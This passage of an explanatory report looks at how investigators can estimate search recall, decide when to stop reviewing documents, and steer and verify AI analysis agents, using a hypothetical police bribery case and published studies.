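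As in the experiments on choosing search terms, the participants had no theory to defend. If a detective's theory biased the search, the display would at least give colleagues a chance to see the bias and question it. None of the studies tested whether colleagues would notice such a bias, or whether people correct their own when the display shows it.

SciNet also had easier material than seized messages, because scientific papers come with keywords that their authors or publishers chose. For seized messages, software would have to extract keywords from short, careless texts full of nicknames and spelling mistakes. The most important word in the bribery case may be one that no well-designed system would display, such as "something" in "a little something for your trouble".

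## How does an analyst know when enough has been found?

A detective who has marked results, edited search terms and corrected the display still has to decide when to stop reading. The results don't show what the search missed, so the detective has to either guess or measure recall, the share of relevant material that the search found. The best-known study of such guesses found they were far too high.

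### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested searches of just under 40,000 documents collected for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries for STAIRS, an IBM system that found documents containing chosen combinations of words. The lawyers read the results and could ask for more searches as often as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search ended only when a lawyer confirmed in writing that he or she was satisfied.

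Blair and Maron then drew random samples from unretrieved parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their search results. Over the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The best search found 79% of the relevant documents and the worst found less than 3%. The recall figures are upper limits, because the parts that nobody sampled may have contained more relevant documents.

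Recall was low mainly because the searchers couldn't predict the words in the documents. They searched for "accident", but people who might be to blame for it wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours following one device through the files under five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time. The searchers also required several words at once to keep the results manageable, which made recall worse. Suppose a query requires five words, and for each word there is a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of it and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. The query will find less than 3% of the relevant documents.

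The lawyers probably didn't notice because about four in five of the documents they read were relevant, so the searches seemed to be working. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because precision was only slightly higher when lawyers were satisfied with the first results (85%), and the difference was not significant. Knowing the case well didn't significantly improve recall either. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves, they averaged 15% recall, compared with 11% for the paralegals.

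Modern search by meaning would catch many of those synonyms, so 20% is not a fair estimate for today's tools. But they also show only what they have found, so a detective reading a page of good results has as little reason as the lawyers had to suspect that most of the evidence is missing from it.

### Continuous active learning

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that the other side has requested, a process called discovery. Because a case can involve millions of documents, lawyers have spent more effort than most professions on finding nearly all the relevant ones. Their main method is continuous active learning, a form of relevance feedback that goes on until the reviewer has seen almost everything relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, give a version that needs no expert tuning.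 In the bribery case, it would work like this:

1. The detective finds one relevant message, or writes a description for the system to treat as one.
2. The system adds 100 random messages and temporarily labels them irrelevant. About two of them will actually be relevant, but the system discards these labels after each round.
3. The system trains a classifier on the labelled messages and uses it to rank the unread ones.
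4. The detective reads the messages at the top of the ranking and marks each as relevant or not.
5. The system adds these judgements to its training data and returns to step 2, until a stopping rule applies.

The first batch is a single message, and each batch is at least a tenth larger than the last. The system therefore retrains most often at the start, when each judgement changes the ranking most. The detective would reach the 1,500th message in the 35th round.

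Cormack and Grossman compared continuous active learning with two other methods in 2014, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. They simulated eight legal reviews, using stored human judgements that included mistakes. One of the other methods trained the classifier on random documents, and the second trained it on documents whose classification was least certain. Continuous active learning required significantly less reading than random training to reach any given recall. The second method could match it only if the reviewers stopped training at the right moment, which they could have known only in hindsight.

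One task was to find documents about fantasy football and betting among 723,537 company documents. A keyword search found 49% of the 8,850 relevant documents. Continuous active learning found 75% after the simulated reviewer had read about 11,000 documents, or 1.5% of the collection. Across the tasks, progress slowed noticeably once about 70% of the relevant documents had been found. A reviewer at that point may be tempted to stop, because they can read for a long time without finding much.

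### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also judge each document itself, following written instructions. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of this approach with active learning on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. *Results Are In* is a summary by Keeling, who led the study, on the website of the company that sells both tools. With active learning, 24 reviewers spent 1,123 hours, while the language model took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. An expert then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the model's output, and judged 73 to be relevant. Measured against the expert's judgements, recall was 88% with the language model and 64% with active learning.

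Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that these figures come from two different tasks. In the active-learning review, people made the final decision on each document. In the other review, the software made it. Comparing like with like gives a different result:

| Who makes the final decision? | Recall with active learning | Recall with the language model |
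|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 64% | 60% |
| Software alone | 97% | 88% |

The reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which lowers recall whichever software is used. But the 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the active-learning system had selected 34,409 documents, three quarters of the collection. A fairer comparison is with another version of active learning, which Cormack and Grossman trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' judgements and which roughly matched the language model. Those judgements would still have taken at least 50 hours at the reviewers' pace. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can save a lot of human time, but weak evidence that it finds more relevant documents. Both sides have an interest in the result, since Cormack and Grossman have promoted active learning for more than a decade.

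Scientists face a similar task when they screen thousands of abstracts for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. *SESR-Eval* (2025) suggests that a language model doing the first screening should reach at least 95% recall with about 50% precision. In the bribery case, the model would select about 380 messages, including 190 of the 200 relevant ones, and the detective could read them all in about an hour.

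AI models vary widely in the share of relevant studies they find. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, which covers five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, while Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports 67.5% and 80% for two other models, which was too low for them to exclude studies unaided. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) lists results from earlier papers that range from 72% to 100%. In one of those papers, GPT-4 classified 91% of more than 24,000 abstracts correctly but found only 76% of the relevant ones.

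The share of relevant items a model finds, called recall, depends on the collection as well as the model. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), several models found most of the relevant studies among 821 abstracts, although they also let through many irrelevant ones. Most models did poorly on a second review, in which only 71 of 7,741 abstracts were relevant. Most of these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But a detective still can't assume that a recall figure from someone else's collection holds for the seized phones.

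### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant results. *The AI risk repository*, a review of research on the risks of AI, describes a plan to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, provided the reviewers had found all the key papers, screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant, and screened more than 10% of the collection. After 1,500 messages, the detective would easily meet the last two conditions, so the decision would depend mostly on the run of 50. Yet even if 2% of the next messages were relevant, the first 50 would all be irrelevant more than a third of the time.

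Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods in simulations on 81 collections that people had already screened in full. Rules that stop the search after a run of irrelevant records did especially badly, partly because a search often stalls and then recovers when it reaches a new group of relevant records. In the bribery case, the detective might run out of messages about payments, then read 100 irrelevant messages before finding the first one about the permit, which leads to 30 more.

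The table adds results for the "target" method from Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*.

| Rule | When to stop | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run of irrelevant results | After a set number in a row | Average recall of 34% across all settings (Repke and colleagues) |
| Knee | When new finds become much rarer | Average recall of 90%, but 36% or less in a tenth of cases (Repke and colleagues) |
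| Target | When the review has found every item in a small random set of relevant ones | Average recall of 99.9%, but people still read 51% to 67% of the collection (Fletcher and Stevenson) |
| Statistical test | When the evidence makes it unlikely that recall is below the target | Never stopped below the target, but often stopped late (Repke and colleagues) |

The target method also takes work to set up, because the detective would have to read about 250 randomly chosen messages to find five relevant ones.

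The statistical test, called CMH, was the only one of the 15 methods that never stopped too early. One of Repke's co-authors helped invent it, but the simulations covered many kinds of review, and the code is public. However, the test requires extra reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a test of this kind that missed a 95% recall target in 0.59% of runs, but saved an average of just 17% of the work compared with reading at random.

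### Estimating how much is missing

Suppose the detective has read 1,500 of the 10,000 messages and found 160 relevant ones. To estimate how many are left, the detective reads a random sample of 500 from the 8,500 unread messages and finds two more. Two in 500 is 0.4%, which suggests that about 34 of the 8,500 are relevant. Estimated recall is therefore 160 out of 194, or about 82%. The true figure, which the detective has no way of knowing, is 80%.

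But two is a very small number to base an estimate on. By chance, the sample might have contained none or five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 missed messages to about 122, which corresponds to recall of roughly 97% to 57%. The method used to calculate the interval would capture the true figure in at least 95% of such samples.

If the police force requires 75% recall, the estimate of 82% isn't enough to justify stopping, because the interval is so wide that the detective may have nearly everything or may be missing more than 40% of the evidence. A safer rule is to stop only when the lower end of the interval is above the target.

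The detective can raise the lower end by taking a larger sample or by reading further down the ranking first. In the third row below, the detective has read the first sample and another 1,000 messages from the top of the ranking and has found 25 more relevant messages in total.

| Messages read | Relevant found | Relevant in a new sample | Estimated missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
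| 1,500 | 160 | 2 of 500 | 34 | 82% | 57% to 97% |
| 1,500 | 160 | 8 of 2,000 | 34 | 82% | 71% to 92% |
| 3,000 | 185 | 2 of 1,000 | 14 | 93% | 79% to 99% |

The larger sample in the second row takes about five and a half hours to read and still leaves the lower end below 75%. In the third row, the lower end is above 75%, and the detective has read 4,000 messages, including the new sample, in about 11 hours instead of 28. Reading down the ranking is a better use of time here because it finds evidence as well as improving the estimate.

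A statistical test leads to the same decision as the interval. Suppose the target is 80% recall. If recall after 1,500 messages were below 80%, at least 41 relevant messages would remain unread. With exactly 41 left, a random sample of 500 unread messages would contain two or fewer about 56% of the time, so finding two is no evidence that the detective has reached the target. Even finding none would not be enough at the usual 5% level, because that would happen about 8% of the time.

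Repeating the sample until the result looks good is also risky. If 41 relevant messages remained and the detective drew five samples of 500, the chance that at least one sample contained none of them would be about one in three. The detective should therefore choose the target, the sample size and the number of checks in advance.

### Judging the sample without seeing the scores

The estimate of 82% recall depends on the detective recognising both relevant messages in the sample. Overlooking one would halve the estimated number of missed messages to 17 and raise estimated recall to 90%. The detective could easily overlook a message if they can see that the software gave it a low score. They would be more likely to read an ambiguous line such as "a little something for your trouble" as innocent, and so repeat the software's mistake they are trying to measure.

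*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance judgements are independent of the process being tested. A detective's judgements aren't independent if they know that every message in the sample came from the low end of the ranking, even if the scores are hidden. A colleague could mix in messages from the top and present them all in random order. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study likewise didn't know which documents came from their own searches.

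The sample also has to cover messages that the detective has already rejected, which number 1,340 after the first 1,500. If 3% of them are relevant after all, the detective has missed another 40, and estimated recall falls from 82% to 68%. Reviewers in the Redgrave study left such documents out of their own check, as Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR*. They sampled only the documents that the software had set aside, found nothing relevant and reported 100% recall. The blind sample of the whole collection gave 64%, because it included the documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

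Sampling only the unread documents also overstated recall in a review in Irish litigation, by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one instance it gave 91% when a fuller sample gave 55%. These figures come from *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), as reported in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. ACEDS also describes two American cases in which courts required samples from the documents marked relevant, those marked irrelevant and those nobody had read.

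In August 2026, another American court required less. Berman (2026) reports in *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* that the court did not make the parties recheck documents they had marked relevant, because the rules don't forbid handing over too much. A police force shouldn't copy that reasoning, since a message wrongly marked relevant can make an innocent person a suspect. The court also refused to order a second check of documents left out before the review began, because the parties had already agreed to sample those. Such a check matters in the bribery case too, because any voice messages the software failed to transcribe may be missing from the 10,000, and no sample of the 10,000 can reveal that.

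Even a blind sample doesn't give an objective answer, because people disagree about relevance. In the Redgrave study, the expert and the reviewers agreed on only 32% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. When the expert later saw the language model's reasons for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed ten to relevant. He may have corrected real mistakes or been swayed by the model's reasons, and Cameron points out that the study had no second expert to settle which. The expert did judge the sample before seeing the model's reasons, which is the right order for measuring recall. A detective can do the same, and ask a colleague to judge the doubtful messages separately.

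### Stopping when the question is answered

High recall is not always necessary. Fletcher and Stevenson propose stopping when the evidence is sufficient to answer the question, however many relevant documents remain unread. They tried this on reviews of medical tests, where the question was whether a test's accuracy was above or below a chosen threshold. One of their rules pools the results of the studies read so far and stops the review when the pooled estimate differs from the threshold by more than the estimate's margin of error.

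In 135 comparisons, this rule led to the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time for one measure of accuracy and 97% for another, although it found on average only 42% and 31% of the relevant documents. It left about three quarters or more of the documents unread. The answers still matched because another small study rarely changes the average once several large ones agree.

An analyst can answer some questions without reading all the evidence. If 30 messages show that an officer and a developer met regularly, a detective doesn't need a 31st to establish that. Guilt is harder to establish, because a single message in which the officer refuses the developer's money could outweigh dozens of suspicious ones. A detective who stops when the case looks strong is likely to miss that message.

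## How can an analyst steer an AI agent that runs the analysis?

A detective who searches by hand sees the effect of each correction on the next page of results. With an AI agent, the detective may see nothing until it finishes. They might ask whether the officer took money from the developer, and an hour later receive a report that took the agent 20 steps, including choosing which phones to search, matching nicknames to people, building a timeline, comparing it with the permit records and writing up the findings.

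The request left many questions open, and the agent had to settle them. It may have taken "money" to mean cash, left out messages with no date, or treated "M. Harris" and "Mike H." as one man. The detective doesn't see these assumptions unless the software displays them, and every later step depends on them. If each of the 20 steps had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them were.

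An agent can also follow several lines of inquiry at once, such as payments, meetings and the permit, so no single page shows the state of the whole analysis. A detective who reads only the final report discovers a mistake after the agent has based the rest of its work on it.

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) identified steering and verification as the main difficulties with AI data analysis tools. They first watched 15 people who regularly analyse data use ChatGPT with a plug-in that wrote and ran code. Of the 301 prompts, 35% were for steering, 25% for exploring the data, 19% for verifying a result and 7% for getting an explanation. In 36 prompts, the user corrected an assumption.

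Users had to work out most of these assumptions from the code, which averaged 24 lines per response. They lost track of assumptions from several responses earlier, and some asked for an undo button. One resorted to telling ChatGPT to "ignore the previous data cleansing steps and do it from scratch".

### Clarifying the goal

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the agent starts, but analysts often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen some results. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about research agents, which search the web and write reports. Users can't fully convey what they know in a first request, and their aims change as findings come in. Analysts therefore need to be able to change the goal after the agent has started.

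*CohortFlow* (2026) describes one way to do this, in an agent that selects groups of patients for medical research. The system keeps the definition of the group in a separate record. Each correction changes one part of the record, and the agent then uses the revised definition. In the bribery case, the record might define a payment as cash or a bank transfer. When the detective learns that the developer paid for the officer's holiday, they can add gifts to the definition without describing the whole case again.

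The agent can also ask questions, but *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may shift responsibility to someone who doesn't know enough to answer. The paper suggests that each question include the reason for the proposed action, the data it would affect and its likely effect on the results. "Should I leave out undated messages?" is a poor question on its own, but the detective can answer it sensibly if the agent adds that there are 300 of them, that leaving them out would make the timeline tidier, and that most come from the officer's phone. Chen and colleagues propose this for future systems and did not test it.

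### Editing the assumptions

After their first study, Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two tools that list the assumptions and let users change them. The stepwise tool divides a task into small steps. For each step, it shows a few assumptions and planned actions, which the user can edit before the software writes the code. The phasewise tool covers the whole task at once, in three phases: assumptions about the data and the desired output, then a plan, then the code. Both tools have a side panel for questions that would otherwise clutter the main analysis.

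Eighteen experienced Python programmers did two tasks with each tool and two with an ordinary chat version, which displayed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the software always failed without help. In one task, for example, participants had to find the five best-rated Nivea products, but the software overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings. Participants knew they had to find such errors. When they thought they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if an error remained.

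| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed in 15 minutes (of 36) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time for completed tasks | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

Participants felt significantly more in control with both new tools, and found it easier to step in when something went wrong and to verify the results. The differences in hints and time were not significant, and there were too few incomplete tasks to compare. Participants found the phasewise tool's screen significantly more overwhelming than the chat.

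The hints make the completion figures hard to interpret. In 31 of the 108 tasks, people said they had finished while an error remained, and they corrected it only after the experimenter pointed it out. A detective gets no such hint, so the 31 premature finishes are closer to what would happen in an investigation than the seven incomplete tasks. The lower number with the stepwise tool may reflect a real benefit, but 18 people are too few to confirm it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that they measured perceived control and that future work should measure actual control.

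Several problems may explain why the greater sense of control did not produce better results. Editing an assumption sometimes appeared to have no effect on the language model's output. When users changed an early step, the software regenerated every later step and erased their edits there. Some users then avoided correcting early steps, even when an early assumption was the natural thing to change. In the bribery case, a detective who has spent half an hour correcting a timeline would hesitate to fix a mistaken identity at the start if doing so erased that work.

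Many participants also wanted to see a result before correcting anything. Even when an assumption looked reasonable, they couldn't tell whether the code would be right, and approving each step delayed the answer. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task without interruption, then let users change it at many points. Others preferred chat because they understood how a typed instruction would affect the software, but not how an edited assumption would.

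Still, being able to edit an assumption can change how people read it. One participant said they became more critical of assumptions they could edit, but would "just go with it" when they couldn't. Participants also ran 82 queries in the side panel, mostly to understand the data, and some used the answers to improve the assumptions. A detective could similarly ask how many messages have no date before deciding whether the agent may leave them out.

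### Editing the plan

A plan is easier to read than code and exists before the agent has done any work, so it seems a good place to intervene. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and, unlike most studies of steering, measured the results. An agent based on GPT-3.5 handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or change each action during execution, some could do both and some neither.

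The table gives the share of tasks with a correct final result.

| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Supervise the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Arrange a trip (good plan, poor choice later) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People's edits lowered the average quality of the plans. Editing helped in the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them, but even then only about one person in ten got the right result. In the three tasks where the plan was already good, people made it worse on average, and in the alarm task this led to significantly more wrong results.

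Supervising the agent's actions helped with the trip. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could see and correct this choice. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly changed the share of correct results. Involvement increased people's workload and did not make them better at telling when to trust the agent. In a task about booking a television repair, at least 90% of those who couldn't edit the flawed plan trusted it.

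As in the experiments on search terms, people who edited the plan had to choose before they saw any results. Someone who supervises the agent's actions reacts to a choice it has already made, which is easier to judge.

The findings may still apply to detectives, even though detectives are experts and these participants were not. The participants presumably knew how alarms work, but they had trouble predicting how the agent would turn a written step into an action, and knowing the bribery case wouldn't teach a detective that. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, and a current agent would probably make better plans and handle two transactions in one step. Users would then have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans that their changes could make worse.

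A plan can still help people follow what an agent is doing, as long as they notice when the plan changes. Participants in an early study for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate software through its screens, struggled to keep track of such changes. So if a user intervenes while the agent is running, Plover presents the revised plan as a proposal with the changes marked. A timeline keeps the earlier versions. A detective who tells an agent to include gifts could then see whether the new plan had also dropped the search for meetings.

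### Pausing and redirecting a run

Most research agents give users little chance to react to early results. Pan and colleagues interviewed eight frequent users and watched them work, and all eight wanted to steer the agent while it was running. One described seeing it drift off course: "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". Users had to wait for the finished report and then ask a follow-up question, which started another long run. The screen might show that the agent was reading a web page, but not what it was looking for there.

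Pan and colleagues built a system that users can interrupt at any point. It shows the research as a conversation, as a diagram of which steps depend on which, and as cards with the details. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a similar agent that writes its plan into a live document. Users can pause the agent, edit the plan or the code, and let it continue. In fully autonomous mode, ResearStudio achieved leading results on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. This suggests that designers can add such controls without weakening the agent, but the test didn't measure whether people who use the controls get better reports.

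*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with the most elaborate controls, designed over six months with three researchers who use AI to analyse data. One AI agent plans the analysis and assigns lines of inquiry to several others, which work in parallel. The analyst watches a diagram that grows from left to right. Each line of inquiry is a card showing its plan and whether it is waiting, running or finished. When a line of inquiry finishes, its card changes to a summary with small symbols for the individual findings, and the analyst can open the code and charts behind each finding.

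Each line across the diagram represents a column of the dataset, such as a player's name or number of followers, and passes through the cards that use that column. This shows the analyst which findings use the same data. Seized messages don't come as a table with many useful columns, so a version for the police could instead draw a line for each person or phone. If only the developer's line passed through a finding, the analyst could see that the finding didn't yet involve the officer.

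The analyst steers the agent by clicking on the diagram. Three of the eight commands change what the agent investigates next, and the other five control individual lines of inquiry.

| Command | Effect | Possible use in the bribery case |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Gives a finding or column more attention in later steps | Look further into the hotel meetings |
| Ignore | Gives it less attention | Leave out the football fixtures |
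| Elaborate | Looks for an explanation of one finding | Ask why the messages stop in March |
| Create | Adds a line of inquiry | Compare payments with permit dates |
| Launch | Starts or resumes a line | Resume the search of the third phone |
| Pause | Suspends a line and keeps its progress | Hold that search until a warrant covers the phone |
| Modify | Changes the plan of a line | Include gifts as well as cash |
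| Terminate | Stops a line for good | Drop a second search for the same payments |

Some commands don't take effect immediately. Focus and Ignore influence the next round of planning but don't affect lines already running, and Terminate lets an active line finish its current operation. This delay matters if the detective needs an agent to stop reading a phone immediately because the warrant doesn't cover it.

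Liu and colleagues first tried the system with two outside analysts. One, a social media analyst, wanted to know what determined a popularity score in a set of tweets. He paused two proposed lines of inquiry, stopped the one about categories and yes-or-no variables, and kept the one about numbers. He then created a follow-up, which produced a formula that accounted for about 95% of the variation in the score. He used the controls efficiently, but nobody checked what the line he stopped would have found.

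The other analyst explored data from a basketball game. He told AdaLens to ignore two columns about the ball's position, and they didn't appear in later rounds, so the command seems to have worked. He then asked why two players' encounters over blocked shots were more frequent in the first period than in the third. The agent gave an explanation, even though a difference between two periods of one game could easily be chance. A detective who asks why the messages stop in March could likewise get a plausible but unsupported explanation, such as a broken phone charger.

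Liu and colleagues also gave 12 students 15 minutes to work through a set of tasks and another ten to explore freely. Nine completed the tasks with only the written instructions. In the free period, nine used Focus or Elaborate without being told to, and five of them edited the wording the software proposed. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, AdaLens averaged 87.08, an excellent score.

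That score shows that the students found AdaLens pleasant and easy to use. Liu and colleagues did not test whether steering made the analyses more accurate, and no group did the same tasks with another tool. All 12 students thought AdaLens would suit long analyses better than a chat window, but they were comparing it with chatbots they remembered. Two said they could steer well only if they kept up with what the agent was doing. Similarly, one of the outside analysts said it was easy "to get lost in the middle" when connected findings were far apart on the diagram.

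### Revising one step afterwards

A finished analysis can be mostly right but have one wrong step. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that lets users return to a single step and change it. Their corrections averaged 13 words, compared with 27.6 when they had to write a new instruction for an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they could point to the cells that needed changing instead of explaining the context again. Shorter instructions mean less work, but not necessarily better spreadsheets.

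MUSE does something similar for agents that build predictive models. It reads the agent's log as the agent works and summarises each stage at five levels of detail, from a title to the raw code. The user can drag a step into the chat to ask about it or correct it. MUSE also flags suspicious steps, explains each warning and suggests repairs. In one example, an agent deletes every row with a missing value, which removes the earliest sales records. The user chooses to keep those rows. An agent that deleted every undated message could damage the bribery case in the same way.

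Chen and colleagues gave 15 people two tasks each, such as predicting which customers will cancel a subscription. Five people used MUSE. Another five used a version of an earlier design called DiLLS, which had layered summaries and generated warnings the same way as MUSE, but didn't let people repair a step from the warning. The last five saw the agent's raw log. The researchers checked every finished model by hand and counted any mistake in preparing the data, training or evaluation as a failure.

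| | Raw log | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings per person | None shown | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Warnings fixed per person | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

People worked significantly faster with MUSE than with the raw log, but not significantly faster than with DiLLS. MUSE users were also the most confident in their results, although their success rate was the same as that of DiLLS users. The groups were so small that a real difference between the two tools could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results suggest that people gained most from seeing what the agent was doing, and less from the extra commands for changing it.

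The repair commands helped people fix more warnings, but people still left more than half unfixed. They mostly acted on warnings with an obvious remedy, such as testing a model on more than one split of the data. They seldom acted on warnings about what the data meant, although more than half of all warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about the dataset. A detective might likewise click to repair a faulty date format but ignore a warning that M. Harris and Mike H. may be different men, because only the warning about the names requires investigation.

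Chen and colleagues also found that the agents rarely crashed or made simple programming errors. They produced results that looked complete but rested on questionable assumptions or unsuitable ways of handling the data. Users who step in only after an error message will therefore miss most of the important mistakes.

Revising one step can also invalidate the steps that followed it. If the detective separates M. Harris from Mike H., the timeline, the link chart and the conclusion may all be wrong. The software can regenerate them and lose the detective's other corrections, as in Kazemitabaar's tools, or keep them unchanged and leave the report inconsistent. One of Kazemitabaar's participants proposed a better solution, in which the software highlights the invalid parts without regenerating them, so the detective can decide which to redo.

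### When is an interruption worth it?

Each chance to steer takes up the analyst's time and attention. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) studied this with thirteen analysts, who examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. A researcher in another room chose and timed suggestions, drawing on prepared texts and ChatGPT, and these appeared beside the analysts' work as if they came from an AI system. This let the team study good suggestions before software could reliably produce them.

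Each analyst saw about 12 suggestions, most of them about planning, such as taking a player's age into account. The analysts adopted 47 of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have built into their work. The same suggestion could be useful or irritating depending on when it appeared. Nine of the 13 analysts said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another moment. Analysts who were carrying out one decision tended to ignore suggestions about a different one, but were open to suggestions close to what they were doing.

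Gu and colleagues drew seven guidelines from the study. An assistant should:

1. agree with the analyst on the goals of the analysis
2. fit its suggestions to the analyst's background
3. offer as much help with planning as the analyst wants, from a single setting to a whole plan
4. make suggestions when the analyst is open to alternatives
5. give the analyst several ways to ask for help
6. encourage critical thinking, so that the analyst doesn't rely on it too much
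7. explain its suggestions in more than one way.

The guideline on timing has the clearest support, because many participants raised it. The guideline on critical thinking addresses a real problem, since one analyst said the assistant had turned her into a "clicking machine", but the study did not test a remedy. The study also had no group without an assistant and did not measure whether the suggestions improved anyone's conclusions, so it can't show whether the half that analysts adopted were the right ones.

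The analysts in that study were doing the work themselves, so they lost little by ignoring a suggestion. When an agent does the work, its errors spread while the analyst is busy elsewhere. Some of the best evidence on when to correct an agent comes from experiments in which software rather than a person makes the corrections. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a small language model supervising other agents achieved more by intervening during the run than by planning the task beforehand or reviewing the work afterwards.

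*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) tested a system that corrects programming agents as they work. It turned 244 failed attempts into successes, and in all of them the first correction came within the first third of the run. This fits the idea that early corrections help more, but doesn't prove it, because the system may also have stepped in early in the runs it failed to rescue. Unlike a detective, software can also monitor every step without getting tired.

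A rough calculation shows how the time a detective spends checking the agent's work compares with the time spent correcting it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent takes one wrong turn in its 20 steps, equally likely at any step. Each check takes the detective two minutes and always reveals any wrong turn made so far. The detective then needs six minutes to correct each step from the wrong turn up to the check.

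| When the detective checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes spent on repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 2 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Every ten steps | 4 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Every five steps | 8 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| After every step | 40 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

A few checks are better than one at the end, but checking every step takes twice as long as fixing mistakes later. The placement of the checks also matters. If 60% of mistakes happen at the first step, when the agent decides who is who and which messages to include, the expected total time is 18.6 minutes with one check halfway, at step ten, and one at the end. Moving the first check to step one cuts this to 12.3 minutes.

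The calculation assumes that the detective will catch every wrong turn, but they won't. Participants in Kazemitabaar's study overlooked errors in more than a quarter of their tasks, and approval fatigue could make more frequent checks even less reliable. The agent can make each check easier by showing a result along with the assumption behind it. For example, when it proposes merging contacts, it can show three messages from each.

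The six minutes a step also covers only the detective's time, not the harm to other people. If the police have already questioned the wrong man, correcting the timeline won't undo that. An agent should therefore always stop before a finding leads to action outside the software, even if it has made no mistakes so far and the detective would rather not be interrupted.

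## How can an analyst check what the system reports?

Suppose the agent's report on the bribery case contains the sentence "The officer and the developer met six times in the month before the permit." The detective has to verify it before anyone acts on it. Good software offers several ways to do so, which expose different mistakes. One is a provenance log, which records the steps people and machines took to produce a finding.

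| Means of checking | What it might reveal | What it might leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the source messages | One message only proposes a meeting | A later message that called off another meeting |
| Intermediate data, such as the agent's list of meetings | The list includes the same lunch twice | A meeting that never reached the list |
| The code or steps | The agent counted every "see you there" as a meeting | A mistake in the transcripts |
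| An independent rerun | A second count gives four meetings | A mistake that both runs share |
| A provenance log | The agent searched only two of the three phones | Whether the men who arranged a meeting ever turned up |

Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to check. If the agent reports that the officer never refused the money, it has no message to link to as evidence. *GANDR* (2026), which describes an automated checker for legal answers, lists such claims as a case its categories don't yet handle properly. To check the claim, the detective would have to sample the unread messages, which is also a way to estimate what a search has missed.

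### Checking the procedure and checking the data

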